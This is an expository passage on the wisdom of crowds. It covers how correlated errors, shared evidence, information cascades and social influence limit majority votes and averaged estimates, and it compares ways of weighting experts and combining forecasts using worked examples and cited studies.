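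Knowing how strongly pairs of voters correlate narrows this range but does not reduce it to a single value. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) models voters connected through a network by letting the share who are right vary from one vote to the next, following a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). In this model, the majority's accuracy need not approach 1, but if a single voter is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than that voter.

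If α is 3 and β is 2, each voter has a competence of 0.6, and the correlation between any two voters being right is 1/6. A majority of three such voters is right 63% of the time, and this approaches 69% as the number of voters grows. In the worst arrangement of the ten questions, the three voters have the same competence and correlation, but their majority is right only 40% of the time. The results differ because correlations between pairs do not determine how all three votes combine.

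A modest amount of copying can also remove the benefit of size. *When diversity in voting trumps ability* uses a classic model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability c and otherwise votes independently, with probability p of being right. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability (1 − c)p, which is below one half if c is more than 1 − 1/(2p). If p is 0.6, that threshold is one in six. Above the threshold, a very large crowd is right only when the leader is, so it is no more accurate than the leader alone.

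An example from machine learning shows how much shared error can reduce the benefit of majority voting. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classifies speakers in recordings of city council meetings with three versions of the same underlying AI model, each given different examples or a different stretch of the recording. The versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best version. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 94.3% of the time. The paper attributes the gain to complementary errors and regards the result as consistent with weak positive correlation. This is a generous reading, because the vote achieved only about an eighth of the improvement expected from independent errors.

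### Jurors who see the same evidence

Voters' judgments may not be independent even if the voters never meet or copy one another. In a trial, all jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and that every juror takes it as proof that the person was there. Adding jurors would not help, because they would rely on the same misleading evidence.

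Their argument concerns what causes the votes. In Condorcet's model, the truth influences each vote separately, as if each juror had investigated the case alone. In a courtroom, the truth influences the evidence, which influences the votes. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten votes would not change the observer's prediction of the eleventh.

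Dietrich and List therefore assume that the votes are independent given the evidence. They also redefine a competent juror as one who is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. The ideal observer interprets the evidence perfectly but does not know the truth. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches one. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit.

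Suppose the evidence points to the correct verdict in 75% of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.7. A juror votes correctly either by reading good evidence correctly or by misreading misleading evidence, so the probability of a correct vote is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. Individually, these jurors are as accurate as the voters of competence 0.6 in the first table.

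| Jurors | Independent votes | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 17 | 80% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% |

The difference is easy to miss in small groups. But a majority vote of 17 independent voters is as accurate as an expert who is right 80% of the time, while a majority of these jurors never reaches that accuracy, however many of them vote.

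The cap also limits how much confidence a verdict can justify. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, a unanimous guilty vote by 12 independent jurors of competence 0.6 makes guilt more than 99% likely. When jurors share the evidence described above, a unanimous guilty vote raises the probability of guilt to only 75%, even if the jury has ten million members. If conviction requires at least a 95% probability of guilt, such a jury's vote can never justify it.

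In earlier models with opinion leaders or schools of thought, the majority's chance of being right usually still approached certainty as the group grew, as Condorcet had found, provided votes were not too highly correlated. In Dietrich and List's model, it approaches a lower limit because the total amount of evidence is fixed. Their model fits courts well, since jurors may use only the evidence the court has admitted. It fits less well where each new member brings new evidence, as when several doctors run separate tests on a patient. Even then, something about the patient's physiology could make all the tests give misleading results.

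The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general conflict between two of Condorcet's premises, independence and competence. Votes are plausibly independent only once we hold fixed everything that influences several voters, such as misleading testimony or a shared way of thinking. But once we hold those influences fixed, in some cases most voters are likely to be wrong. A revised theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann allows for such cases, provided that voters' competence is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. Larger groups of equally competent voters are then more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability does not approach certainty. This conclusion is more believable than Condorcet's and still supports adding voters, although the gain may soon become negligible.

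### Weighting the votes

A group that knows its members' competences can do better than give everyone one vote. Assume that the two options, A and B, are equally likely at the start, that votes are independent, and that each voter i is right with probability pᵢ whichever option is correct. If A is correct, the probability of the observed votes is the product of pᵢ for everyone who chose A and 1 − pᵢ for everyone who chose B. If B is correct, the two are swapped. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds in favour of A:

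(product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over A's supporters) / (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over B's supporters).

The group should choose A if these odds are above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each voter's best weight is

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

and the option with the larger total wins. A voter at 0.5 has a weight of zero, and a voter at 0.4 has a negative weight, because that person's vote is evidence for the other option. The agents in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) apply a cruder version of this rule to themselves by estimating their own reliability and abstaining when it is low.

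An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a voter who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If five such voters all disagree with the expert, their combined weight is 2.03, so the expert prevails, with a 54% chance of being right. Six such voters have a combined weight of 2.43 and overrule the expert, with a 56% chance of being right.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013) credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush. Their paper, *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, studies how well it performs when the voters' competences are known and when they have to be estimated. Estimation is risky near the extremes. For example, the formula would give infinite weight to someone who has answered five out of five questions correctly, because that person's observed accuracy is 100%.

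### When the best member should decide alone

If all voters are equally competent, better than chance and independent, a majority vote of three or more is right more often than any one of them. This can fail when competence varies. In a group of three, the best member is outvoted only when both others disagree with them, so majority voting beats the best member only if the other two have a larger combined weight. If the other two are each right 60% of the time, the best member's competence must be below 69%. The limit is 84% if they are each right 70% of the time, and 94% if they are each right 80% of the time.

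In a group of any size, the best member should decide alone when that person's weight exceeds the combined weight of everyone else. An expert who is right 90% of the time, with five independent colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, meets this condition. With six such colleagues, the best weighting overrules the expert only when all six disagree with the expert, and it raises accuracy from 90% to 90.1%. The more common choice is between following the expert and taking a simple majority vote. That choice is much easier, because a majority of the same seven people is right only 79.3% of the time.

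As with averaged estimates, this assumes the group knows who the expert is. Here, following the member the group picks as its expert beats a plain majority vote only if the group has more than about a 64% chance of picking correctly.

The weights also assume that votes are independent, so they can be wrong when voters share evidence. Under the formula, four jurors who agree and are each right 60% of the time outweigh one expert who is right 80% of the time, because their combined odds are about 5 to 1 and the expert's are 4 to 1. But if the jurors all rely on the same evidence, and it is right 75% of the time, their agreement can never be worth more than 3 to 1. An expert with separate evidence should then outweigh any number of them.

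## Shared errors and social influence

People's errors can be correlated for three reasons. They may share information, as when jurors who hear the same misleading testimony make the same mistake without speaking to one another. They may share a bias that comes from the way people think about a question. Or they may copy answers they see or hear from others.

Suppose 50 passengers estimate how late their train will be. They may all guess too low because people tend to underestimate delays. They may all have read the same out-of-date departure board. Or one passenger may have said "ten minutes" aloud and the rest repeated it. Asking 500 passengers instead of 50 would not help in any of these cases, because the shared part of the error in the correlation formula stays the same no matter how many people are asked.

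Changing the procedure can help, but each cause of error needs a different change. Asking passengers how late the last ten trains were may reduce the bias. Because the board is out of date, the group needs a second source of information, such as a call to the previous station. Having everyone write down a guess before anyone speaks prevents copying, but it doesn't correct the bias or the board.

### A bias the whole crowd shares

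Betting on American football shows how a shared bias works. Bookmakers set a point spread, a number of points that they subtract from the favourite's score. If the spread is 7 and the favourite wins 24–20, people who bet on the favourite lose. Bettors therefore have to judge whether the favourite will win by more than the spread, but they are tempted to answer the easier question of which team is better.

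In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and colleagues ran a season-long experiment in which fans wagered more than $20,000 on professional games. The point spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, so underdogs were the better bet on average. Fans still chose favourites more often, even when they knew about the disadvantage, and their bias grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues think the fans may have explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced their reliance on intuition.

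Fans' predictions were unbiased and more accurate when they estimated the point difference between the teams instead of betting against a spread. They evidently knew enough to predict well, but the wording of the betting question had kept them from using that knowledge.

In a smaller study by Walker (2016), 46 people predicted 23 basketball games and chose the favourite against the spread 60.3% of the time. A majority vote would make such a preference much stronger, as with the jurors who leaned towards acquittal. If 101 bettors each had an independent 60% chance of choosing the favourite in every game, their majority would choose it in about 98% of games.

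Real betting markets show the same preference. In *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Shank found that the favourite's share of wagers rises as more people bet on a game. Popular games may simply attract more casual bettors, but the finding gives no sign that a bigger crowd corrects the bias. *Revisiting the Balanced Book Hypothesis* reports that bettors in the 2020 season preferred big favourites, while underdogs won more often than they would have in an efficient market.

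### Information cascades

Copying can mislead a crowd even if everyone in it reasons well. In an information cascade, people see what others chose before them and reasonably copy those choices, ignoring their own information. Economists published the standard models of these cascades in 1992.

Suppose one of two new restaurants, A and B, is better, and each diner has a private tip that is right 60% of the time. Diners arrive one by one and see which restaurant each earlier diner chose, but not their tips. A diner who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own tip.

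1. The first diner has only a tip to go on and follows it. Suppose it favours A.
2. The second diner infers the first diner's tip from that choice. If the second tip also favours A, the diner chooses A. If it favours B, the two tips cancel out and the diner follows their own, choosing B. Either way, the choice reveals the tip.
3. If the first two diners both chose A, the third knows of two tips for A. A tip for B would leave the evidence two to one for A, so the third diner chooses A whatever their own tip says.
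4. The fourth diner realises that the third would have chosen A with either tip, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth diner is in the same position as the third and also chooses A, as does everyone who comes later.

If the first two diners choose different restaurants, their tips cancel out and the third diner starts afresh. A cascade has begun by the tenth diner about 97% of the time. It settles on the better restaurant with probability

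0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69.

The long line outside restaurant A is only as informative as a two-vote lead. Later diners who follow it still do better than they would by relying on their own tips, which are right 60% of the time. But if 101 diners had voted on their tips before seeing anyone's choice, the majority would have been right 98% of the time.

*Making better decisions in groups*, a review, gives the example of shoppers who join a long queue at a market stall despite doubting the quality of the goods, because they assume the people ahead of them have a good reason to be there. If shoppers shared their evidence as well as their choices, later arrivals could correct early mistakes. Numerical estimates also reveal more than a choice between two options, since someone who is half persuaded can move their estimate halfway towards the group's.

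### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing other people's answers affects numerical estimates. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing, depending on the question.

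Some first answers were so high that the mean estimate of Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured the crowd's accuracy with the geometric mean, in which an answer ten times too high offsets one ten times too low. The geometric mean of the first answers was 132.

When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, so the range would have been a less reliable guide for an outsider who consulted the group. The students still became more confident than those who had not seen other people's answers.

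The word "undermine" in the title is too strong if it refers to the aggregate's accuracy, which stayed about the same. By the squared-error identity, if the spread falls and the crowd's error does not change, the average member's error must fall. In the doctoral dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) reports that Farrell confirmed this in a re-analysis. The crowd lost part of its advantage over its average member because the members had improved. The misplaced confidence is a more serious problem, since close agreement looks like strong evidence to anyone who does not know how it came about.

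Lorenz and colleagues also note that the crowd's error declined slightly, especially when students saw the average. They attribute this to their choice of questions, on which most students guessed too low. The average the students saw was usually too high, so it pulled them up towards the truth. Becker argues that the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement.

### Whose answer gains weight

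Other studies of social influence have also had mixed results. Simoiu and colleagues ran versions of their 1,000-question study in which people could see others' answers. *Communication speeds up but impairs the consensus decision* reports that herding sometimes made the crowd worse, while communication sometimes made it better.

A model by the statistician Morris DeGroot helps to explain why. Each person's new answer is a weighted average of their old answer and the answers they see:

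new answer = α × own answer + (1 − α) × average of the others' answers,

where α is the weight people give to their own answer. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 90, 130 and 140, so that their mean is 120. Each sees the average of the other two. In the table, α is 0.5 for everyone except a person who holds firm, for whom it is 0.9.

| Who holds firm | Revised answers | Mean | Crowd's error |
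|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 112.5, 122.5, 125 | 120 | 20 |
| The person who said 90 | 94.5, 122.5, 125 | 114 | 14 |
| The person who said 140 | 112.5, 122.5, 137 | 124 | 24 |

The answers move closer together in every row, but the crowd becomes more accurate only when the most accurate person holds firm. People who revise less have more influence on the final mean, so the effect on the crowd's accuracy depends on whether they also tend to be more accurate.

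Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that a network's structure affects whether social influence makes a group's estimates more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as counting sweets in a jar or estimating what percentage of a crowd wore hats. In each of 13 trials, they put 40 people in a decentralised network, where each person saw the average answer of four others, and another 40 in a centralised one, where everyone else saw only the answer of one randomly chosen person. Participants gave one answer alone and then revised it twice. A control group revised without seeing anyone's answers.

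In the decentralised networks, the spread of answers fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the crowd's mean fell by about 10%, and it fell in 12 of the 13 trials. The control groups' means did not improve significantly. More accurate people made smaller revisions, even after Becker and colleagues adjusted for how far each person's first answer was from the answers they saw. The crowd's mean improved most on the questions where this tendency was strongest.

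The crowd's error was only about a tenth lower than before it saw any answers. At that earlier stage, an average of 35% of individuals had been more accurate than the crowd's mean, but the experiment did not test whether anyone could have identified them.

The centralised networks did not reliably become more or less accurate on average. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first answer pulled the crowd towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the crowd away. Chance determined who was at the centre, so that person's influence was unrelated to their accuracy.

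In *Is the true 'wisdom of the crowd' to copy successful individuals?* (2012), Andrew King and colleagues asked people to guess the number of sweets in a jar, and deliberately gave accurate guessers influence over others. The jar held 752 sweets. The Dish's *The Key To Groupthink* (2011) reports that 82 people with no information about other guesses had a median guess of 751. Groups that saw a random earlier guess did worse, but groups that saw the best earlier guess also did well, with a median of 795.

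Copying the best guess removed much of the error that other copying had introduced, but the resulting median of 795 was still further from the truth than the median of 751 from independent guesses. The experimenters could identify the best guess only because they knew how many sweets were in the jar. Outside a laboratory, people have to infer who is accurate from past performance or reputation.

*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* describes a quiz in which some participants could see how successful others had been or how often they had been copied. When this information was available, participants who copied more scored higher. Without it, the evidence that copying helped was weak. But the estimates with and without the information overlap considerably, so the experiment gives only modest support to the idea that visible records make copying more useful.

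Resistance to social influence may help to identify accurate people. Becker reports that Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) re-analysed the Zurich data and found that students closer to the truth revised their estimates less. Their paper, *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, uses this pattern to improve a crowd's estimate by picking out the people who resist influence.

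Decentralised networks may not always be better. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. But in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depends on people's first answers. Decentralised influence worked better when those answers roughly followed a bell curve, and centralised influence worked better when a few answers were extremely high.

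They attribute this to a few enormous guesses, which can dominate a plain mean, whereas a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one. This is a better reason to distrust the mean than to give one person extra influence, because whoever collects the answers can limit the effect of extreme guesses by taking the median. The re-analysis also assumes that any interaction makes influence more centralised than it was among people answering alone, so its comparisons are not limited to networks that experimenters designed to be centralised or decentralised.

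Nearly all of this evidence comes from numerical estimates. Becker suggests that yes-or-no questions may give different results, because confident people seem to be more accurate on them only when the majority is already right. The most confident football fans might have been those who relied most on the faulty intuition, so the bias could have grown stronger if the fans had discussed their bets.

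### Groups that reason together

Participants in these experiments saw other people's answers but not their reasons. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) instead studied discussion, with a live audience of 5,180 people. A speaker asked eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and gave people 20 seconds to answer each one alone. The audience then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

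The main analysis used the 280 groups of five with complete data. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups, 20 people in all, gave 49% less error than averaging the first answers of all 1,400 members. Most of the error left after averaging 1,400 answers must have been shared, so discussion must have reduced that shared error for the groups to do so much better.

On questions that the groups had not discussed, answering a second time reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so a second chance to answer does not explain the gain. The agreed answers were also more accurate than those Navajas and colleagues calculated from the members' first answers using seven simple rules, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. Certain members gaining influence therefore may not explain the whole improvement, because a group can also work out an answer that none of its members had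 at the start.

Discussion made answers more alike within each group but increased the differences between groups. After the discussions, averaging answers from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of answers from people who had been in the same groups. This is consistent with people sharing errors after talking together, and it suggests holding several separate discussions instead of one large one.

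In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford calls the result compelling but notes that one minute is a short time for five people to discuss anything, and that the live event gave little insight into what the groups did. Stafford also wanted another research team to replicate it. In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) have since repeated the experiment in online chatrooms and recorded the conversations. Two of the original researchers worked on the new study, so it is not the independent replication Stafford wanted, although the paper also cites earlier replications.

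The chatroom study had 500 participants in 125 groups of four. On the researchers' standardised scale, the groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the average of each group's first answers. The more accurate and more confident members contributed about as much to the conversations as the others did, so a few dominant experts probably did not produce the improvement.

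Raters then scored how much each group had combined its members' first guesses and how much it had broken the problem into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, a group might compare it to a 100-storey building, allow 3.5 metres per storey and get 350 metres, which is 26 metres too high. Groups that broke the problem down more had smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20).

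A second experiment, with 240 people, provides stronger evidence because the researchers randomly chose which groups to tell to break the problem into parts. Those groups were more accurate than groups told to combine their first guesses. In a third experiment, with 160 people, the advantage appeared when groups used the method together, but not when individuals used it alone.

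## Picking experts or weighting the crowd

Discussion improves a crowd's answer by changing what its members think. But someone who already has a set of answers, such as a finance director reading a newspaper's survey of economists, can only decide whose to use and how much weight to give them. If the economists have track records, the director could follow the one with the best record, average all the answers, average the answers of the few most accurate economists (a select crowd), or weight each answer by the economist's estimated accuracy.

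### Four policies on a short record

Suppose five economists have each made three forecasts. In these invented figures, their errors are independent and unbiased. The director sees the errors but not the last column.

| Economist | Past errors | Mean squared error so far | Long-run mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9, +7, −5 | 52 | 36 |
| B | +4, −9, +8 | 54 | 64 |
| C | +3, −7, +4 | 25 | 100 |
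| D | −12, +10, −15 | 156 | 196 |
| E | +25, −16, +12 | 342 | 400 |

C has the best record but is really the third-best forecaster. To weight everyone, the director divides 1 by each economist's mean squared error so far and scales the results to add up to 100%. C gets 46% of the weight and E gets 3%.

The next table gives the expected squared error of the fourth forecast under each policy. The second column applies if the record is so long that luck has averaged out. The third applies if the five economists are equally skilled, with the same average accuracy as before, and their three-forecast records differ only by luck.

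| Policy | Skill differs, short record | Skill differs, very long record | Equal skill, short record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the past winner | 100 | 36 | 159 |
| Average everyone | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Average the top three | 22 | 22 | 53 |
| Weight by estimated accuracy | 27 | 16 | 50 |

With a short record, the select crowd does best. The director has ranked the top three in the wrong order, but the order doesn't matter because they all get the same weight. Exact weights do best only when the record is long. If the economists are equally skilled, both policies discard useful forecasts, and averaging everyone is best. Even when skill differs, averaging everyone narrowly beats following A, the best economist, whose expected squared error is 36.

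Real economists share much of their error. A shared error with a variance of 100 would add 100 to every number in the second table. The policies would rank the same, but the differences between them would be proportionally much smaller.

### Why past winners fall back

C's expected fall from 25 to 100 is an example of regression to the mean. A good record reflects both skill and luck, and winners have usually had more luck than most, but only skill carries over to the next forecast.

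The size of the fall depends on how much skill varies and how long the record is. Suppose forecasters' long-run average errors have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that a forecaster's results on single questions scatter around their own average with standard deviation s. If someone's error has averaged x over n questions, the best linear estimate of their long-run average is

μ + (x − μ) × τ²/(τ² + s²/n).

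The last fraction is the share of a forecaster's lead that should last. The table gives this share when s is 8.

| Past questions | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 16 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 64 | 50% | 80% | 94% |

If the average forecaster misses by 12 and the spread of skill, τ, is 2, someone who has missed by an average of 6 over four questions should miss by about 10.8 in future. If that average came from 64 questions, the estimate would be 7.2. When τ is half as large, a record must be four times as long to be equally informative.

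The larger the panel, the more its best record tends to overstate the forecaster's skill. If 50 equally skilled forecasters miss by 12 on average and luck follows a bell curve, the luckiest would typically miss by an average of only about 3 over four questions.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey for the second half of 2005. For the first half of 2006, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for GDP growth and 32nd for inflation. Regression to the mean alone would move a winner back towards the middle of the panel, but not below it, so Sohn may also have had bad luck.

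Skill persists in some contests. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, studied about 2.5 million players of an online game in which people pick teams of English Premier League footballers and score points based on the footballers' performance. Players' past rank and years of experience explained 23% of the variance in their scores the following season. Players in the top tenth by past rank later scored over 50 points more than those in the next tenth, where a typical total was about 1,800. According to *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong*, groups of 10 to 100 top players were clearly better than larger crowds at predicting which footballers would do well.

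### Select crowds

Mannes and colleagues tested select crowds on two kinds of data. The first was 40 sets of laboratory data, in which nearly 1,400 people made 31,700 estimates of things like distances, prices and temperatures. The second was roughly 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. The researchers ranked the judges either on the latest result or on their whole record, and used only earlier results to choose whom to follow. The table gives each policy's error as a percentage of the average judge's.

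| Policy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 63% | 79% |
| Best judge on latest result | 88% | 85% |
| Best judge on whole record | 75% | 90% |
| Select crowd on latest result | 66% | 74% |
| Select crowd on whole record | 58% | 76% |

The figures for select crowds are averages over crowds of two to ten people, so they do not depend on picking the best size afterwards. Select crowds clearly beat the best identifiable judge in both kinds of data, but their advantage over the whole crowd was statistically clear only for economists ranked on their latest result. In the laboratory, no select crowd chosen on a single result beat the whole crowd's average.

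These figures come from an early draft. The published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), covers 90 data sets and recommends crowds of five. Olsson and Loveday note in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (2015) that crowds of roughly 5 to 13 people did best in the 2014 paper's results. Soll told the Fuqua School of Business that when the researchers ranked economists on the previous five quarters, the average of the top ten was more accurate than that of the full panel, and adding more economists made it worse.

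People tend to choose too few experts. In another experiment by Mannes and colleagues, 80 students chose which of 11 economists to rely on for 24 half-yearly forecasts of an American interest rate. They earned more if their choices were more accurate. Half could choose either one economist or the average of all 11, and they chose one economist 80% of the time. The other half could average any subset, and most often chose two economists.

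Averaging all 11 economists every time would have given an average error of 0.48, lower than eight of them achieved individually. Only 16 of the 80 students did better. Always averaging the previous round's top two would have given 0.51, the top three 0.47 and the top six 0.46. A select crowd could therefore have improved on the full average, but only slightly, and the students' popular choice of two was too small.

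### Weighting people by what they add

A forecaster with a mediocre record can still improve a crowd if they are right when the others are wrong. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) measure each person's contribution as how much worse the crowd's past scores would have been, on average, without them. They then drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

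Suppose nine people give an event an 80% chance and a tenth gives it 30%. The mean is 75%, or 80% without the tenth person. Including the tenth person improves the crowd's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.5625 if the event does not happen, and worsens it from 0.04 to 0.0625 if it does.

If such events happen 75% of the time, the tenth person's contribution is positive, because they move the mean to exactly the right probability. But their own average Brier score is 0.39, compared with 0.19 for each of the others, so a select crowd chosen on individual scores would leave this person out.

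Budescu and Chen tested the method on volunteers who had forecast current events on a website. They included the 420 people who had answered at least 10 of 104 questions, and set the weights for each question using all the other questions. The table shows their results converted to Brier scores.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |
| Positive contributors, weighted equally | 0.135 |
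| All 420 people, weighted equally | 0.163 |
| Top scorers, weighted by their own past scores | 0.199 |
| All 420 people, weighted by their own past scores | 0.227 |

Weighting by individual scores did much worse than equal weighting. Budescu and Chen attribute this to forecasters tending to do well or badly on the same questions, so that individual scores do little to distinguish them. The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so some may have scored well because they picked easy ones. Measuring a person's contribution is less vulnerable to this, because it involves comparing the crowd's performance with and without them on the same questions.

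Setting the weights for one question from all the others uses later results to weight earlier forecasts, which no one could do in practice. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on 90 new questions, updating the weights only as each question was resolved. The crowd's Brier score was 0.121 with contribution weights and 0.164 with equal weights, and contribution weights did better on 71 of the 90 questions. On economic questions, where the method had only about ten positive contributors, contribution weights did worse than equal weights (0.214 against 0.163).

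In a second study, they applied the method to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. It raised the score of the crowd's inflation forecasts from 57.9 to 61.0, on a scale where 100 is perfect and a forecaster who knows nothing would score 57.1. Averaging only the top six contributors' forecasts gave 62.6, although the researchers chose six only after comparing the results for many group sizes.

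For GDP growth, both the plain and the weighted average scored below the uninformed forecaster, so there was little expertise to find. Skill also did not transfer well between the two subjects, as only 27% of the economists made positive contributions to both.

Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran for several years. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind it, the method works best when the crowd has gained expertise through training or teamwork.

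Olsson and Loveday compared selection methods on American and European surveys of economists, using 30 combinations of region, period, indicator and forecasting horizon. They divided each method's squared error by the whole crowd's, so a ratio below 1 means the method beat the crowd. A select crowd ranked on the past four quarters averaged 0.84. Positive contributors averaged 0.89 with equal weights and 0.96 with contribution weights, which were also much less consistent. Olsson and Loveday suggest that a short history can show who contributes but not exactly how much.

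These ratios are probably too favourable. In 24 of the 30 combinations, the economists forecast the same calendar-year figure in several successive quarters. Ranking them on their previous forecast, as the procedure describes, usually requires knowing the figure they are still trying to predict. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) avoids this by letting a forecast's error affect the weights only after the outcome is available.

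### Cooke's method

A panel assessing the risk of a volcanic eruption or a nuclear accident cannot wait for real outcomes to judge its experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing experts on questions from their field to which only the organiser knows the answers.

For each test question, experts usually give a median and a range that they believe has a 90% chance of containing the answer. The method first scores whether their probabilities are statistically believable. Over 20 questions, about one answer should fall below the range, one above it, and nine on each side of the median within it. If five answers fall in each of these four regions instead, the probability of a mismatch this large by chance is below 0.001, and the expert's score is close to zero. The method also scores how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ones. An expert's weight is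 the product of the two scores, and experts whose probabilities are not believable enough can get no weight.

A fair test scores the weighted panel on questions that weren't used to set the weights. According to Budescu and Chen, comparisons by Clemen (2008) and by Lin and Cheng (2009) found that weighted panels generally did better than both equally weighted panels and the best expert. They also report that a different scoring rule or set of test questions can give different weights, and that, according to Soll and Larrick, such methods tend to put too much weight on a few people. This matters most when the test questions poorly match the real ones. For example, a volcanologist may know the records of past eruptions very well and still be poor at predicting the next one.

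### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published *The Combination of Forecasts*, which combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could be more accurate than either. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, the best weight on the first is

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

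and the second gets the rest. In theory these weights are never worse than equal ones. In practice, economists who estimate them from past errors often find that a simple average does better. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, in a study of output growth in seven countries.

The main explanation is that estimated weights contain errors of their own. Using a weight that differs from w raises the expected squared error by the square of the difference, multiplied by the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. Equal weights are wrong by a fixed amount, ½ − w. Estimated weights are wrong by a random amount, which adds

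var(ŵ) × var(y₁ − y₂),

where ŵ is the estimated weight and y₁ and y₂ are the forecasts. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* gives this term and credits the explanation to Claeskens and colleagues (2016). If the estimate is right on average, estimating the weights is worthwhile only when its standard error is smaller than the distance between the best weight and one half.

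Suppose two forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviations of 10 and 12. The best weight on the first is 59%, which gives an expected squared error of 59, compared with 61 for equal weights. A forecaster who estimates the weight by regression on past errors needs at least 32 past results, or eight years of quarterly data, to beat equal weights on average.

The problem gets worse with more forecasters. With m forecasters, n past results and normal errors, estimating the weights this way multiplies the lowest achievable squared error by

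1 + (m − 1)/(n − m).

With ten forecasters and 20 past results, estimating the weights multiplies the error of the best weights by 1.9, so equal weights do better unless the best weights would cut the equal-weight error nearly in half. With 40 past results, the factor falls to 1.3. For a panel of 35 economists surveyed quarterly, the regression used to estimate the weights would have no unique solution until more than eight years of results were available.

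Correlated errors make the weights especially unstable. If the errors of the two forecasts in the example have a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are 129% on the better forecast and −29% on the worse one. At 0.8, the worse forecast's weight is +8%. A modest mistake about the correlation can therefore change the sign of a weight. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), which combines forecasts of stock market returns, allows negative weights because they can offset consistently wrong forecasts. It also warns that estimation error may harm the result in small samples.

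Equal weighting is not always the most accurate method. Olsson and Loveday describe a 2013 study by Genre and colleagues in which a simple average of forecasts from the European survey beat many other methods for GDP growth and unemployment, but not for inflation, and no method was consistently best. This fits Budescu and Chen's finding that forecasters in the same survey showed useful differences in skill on inflation but few on growth.

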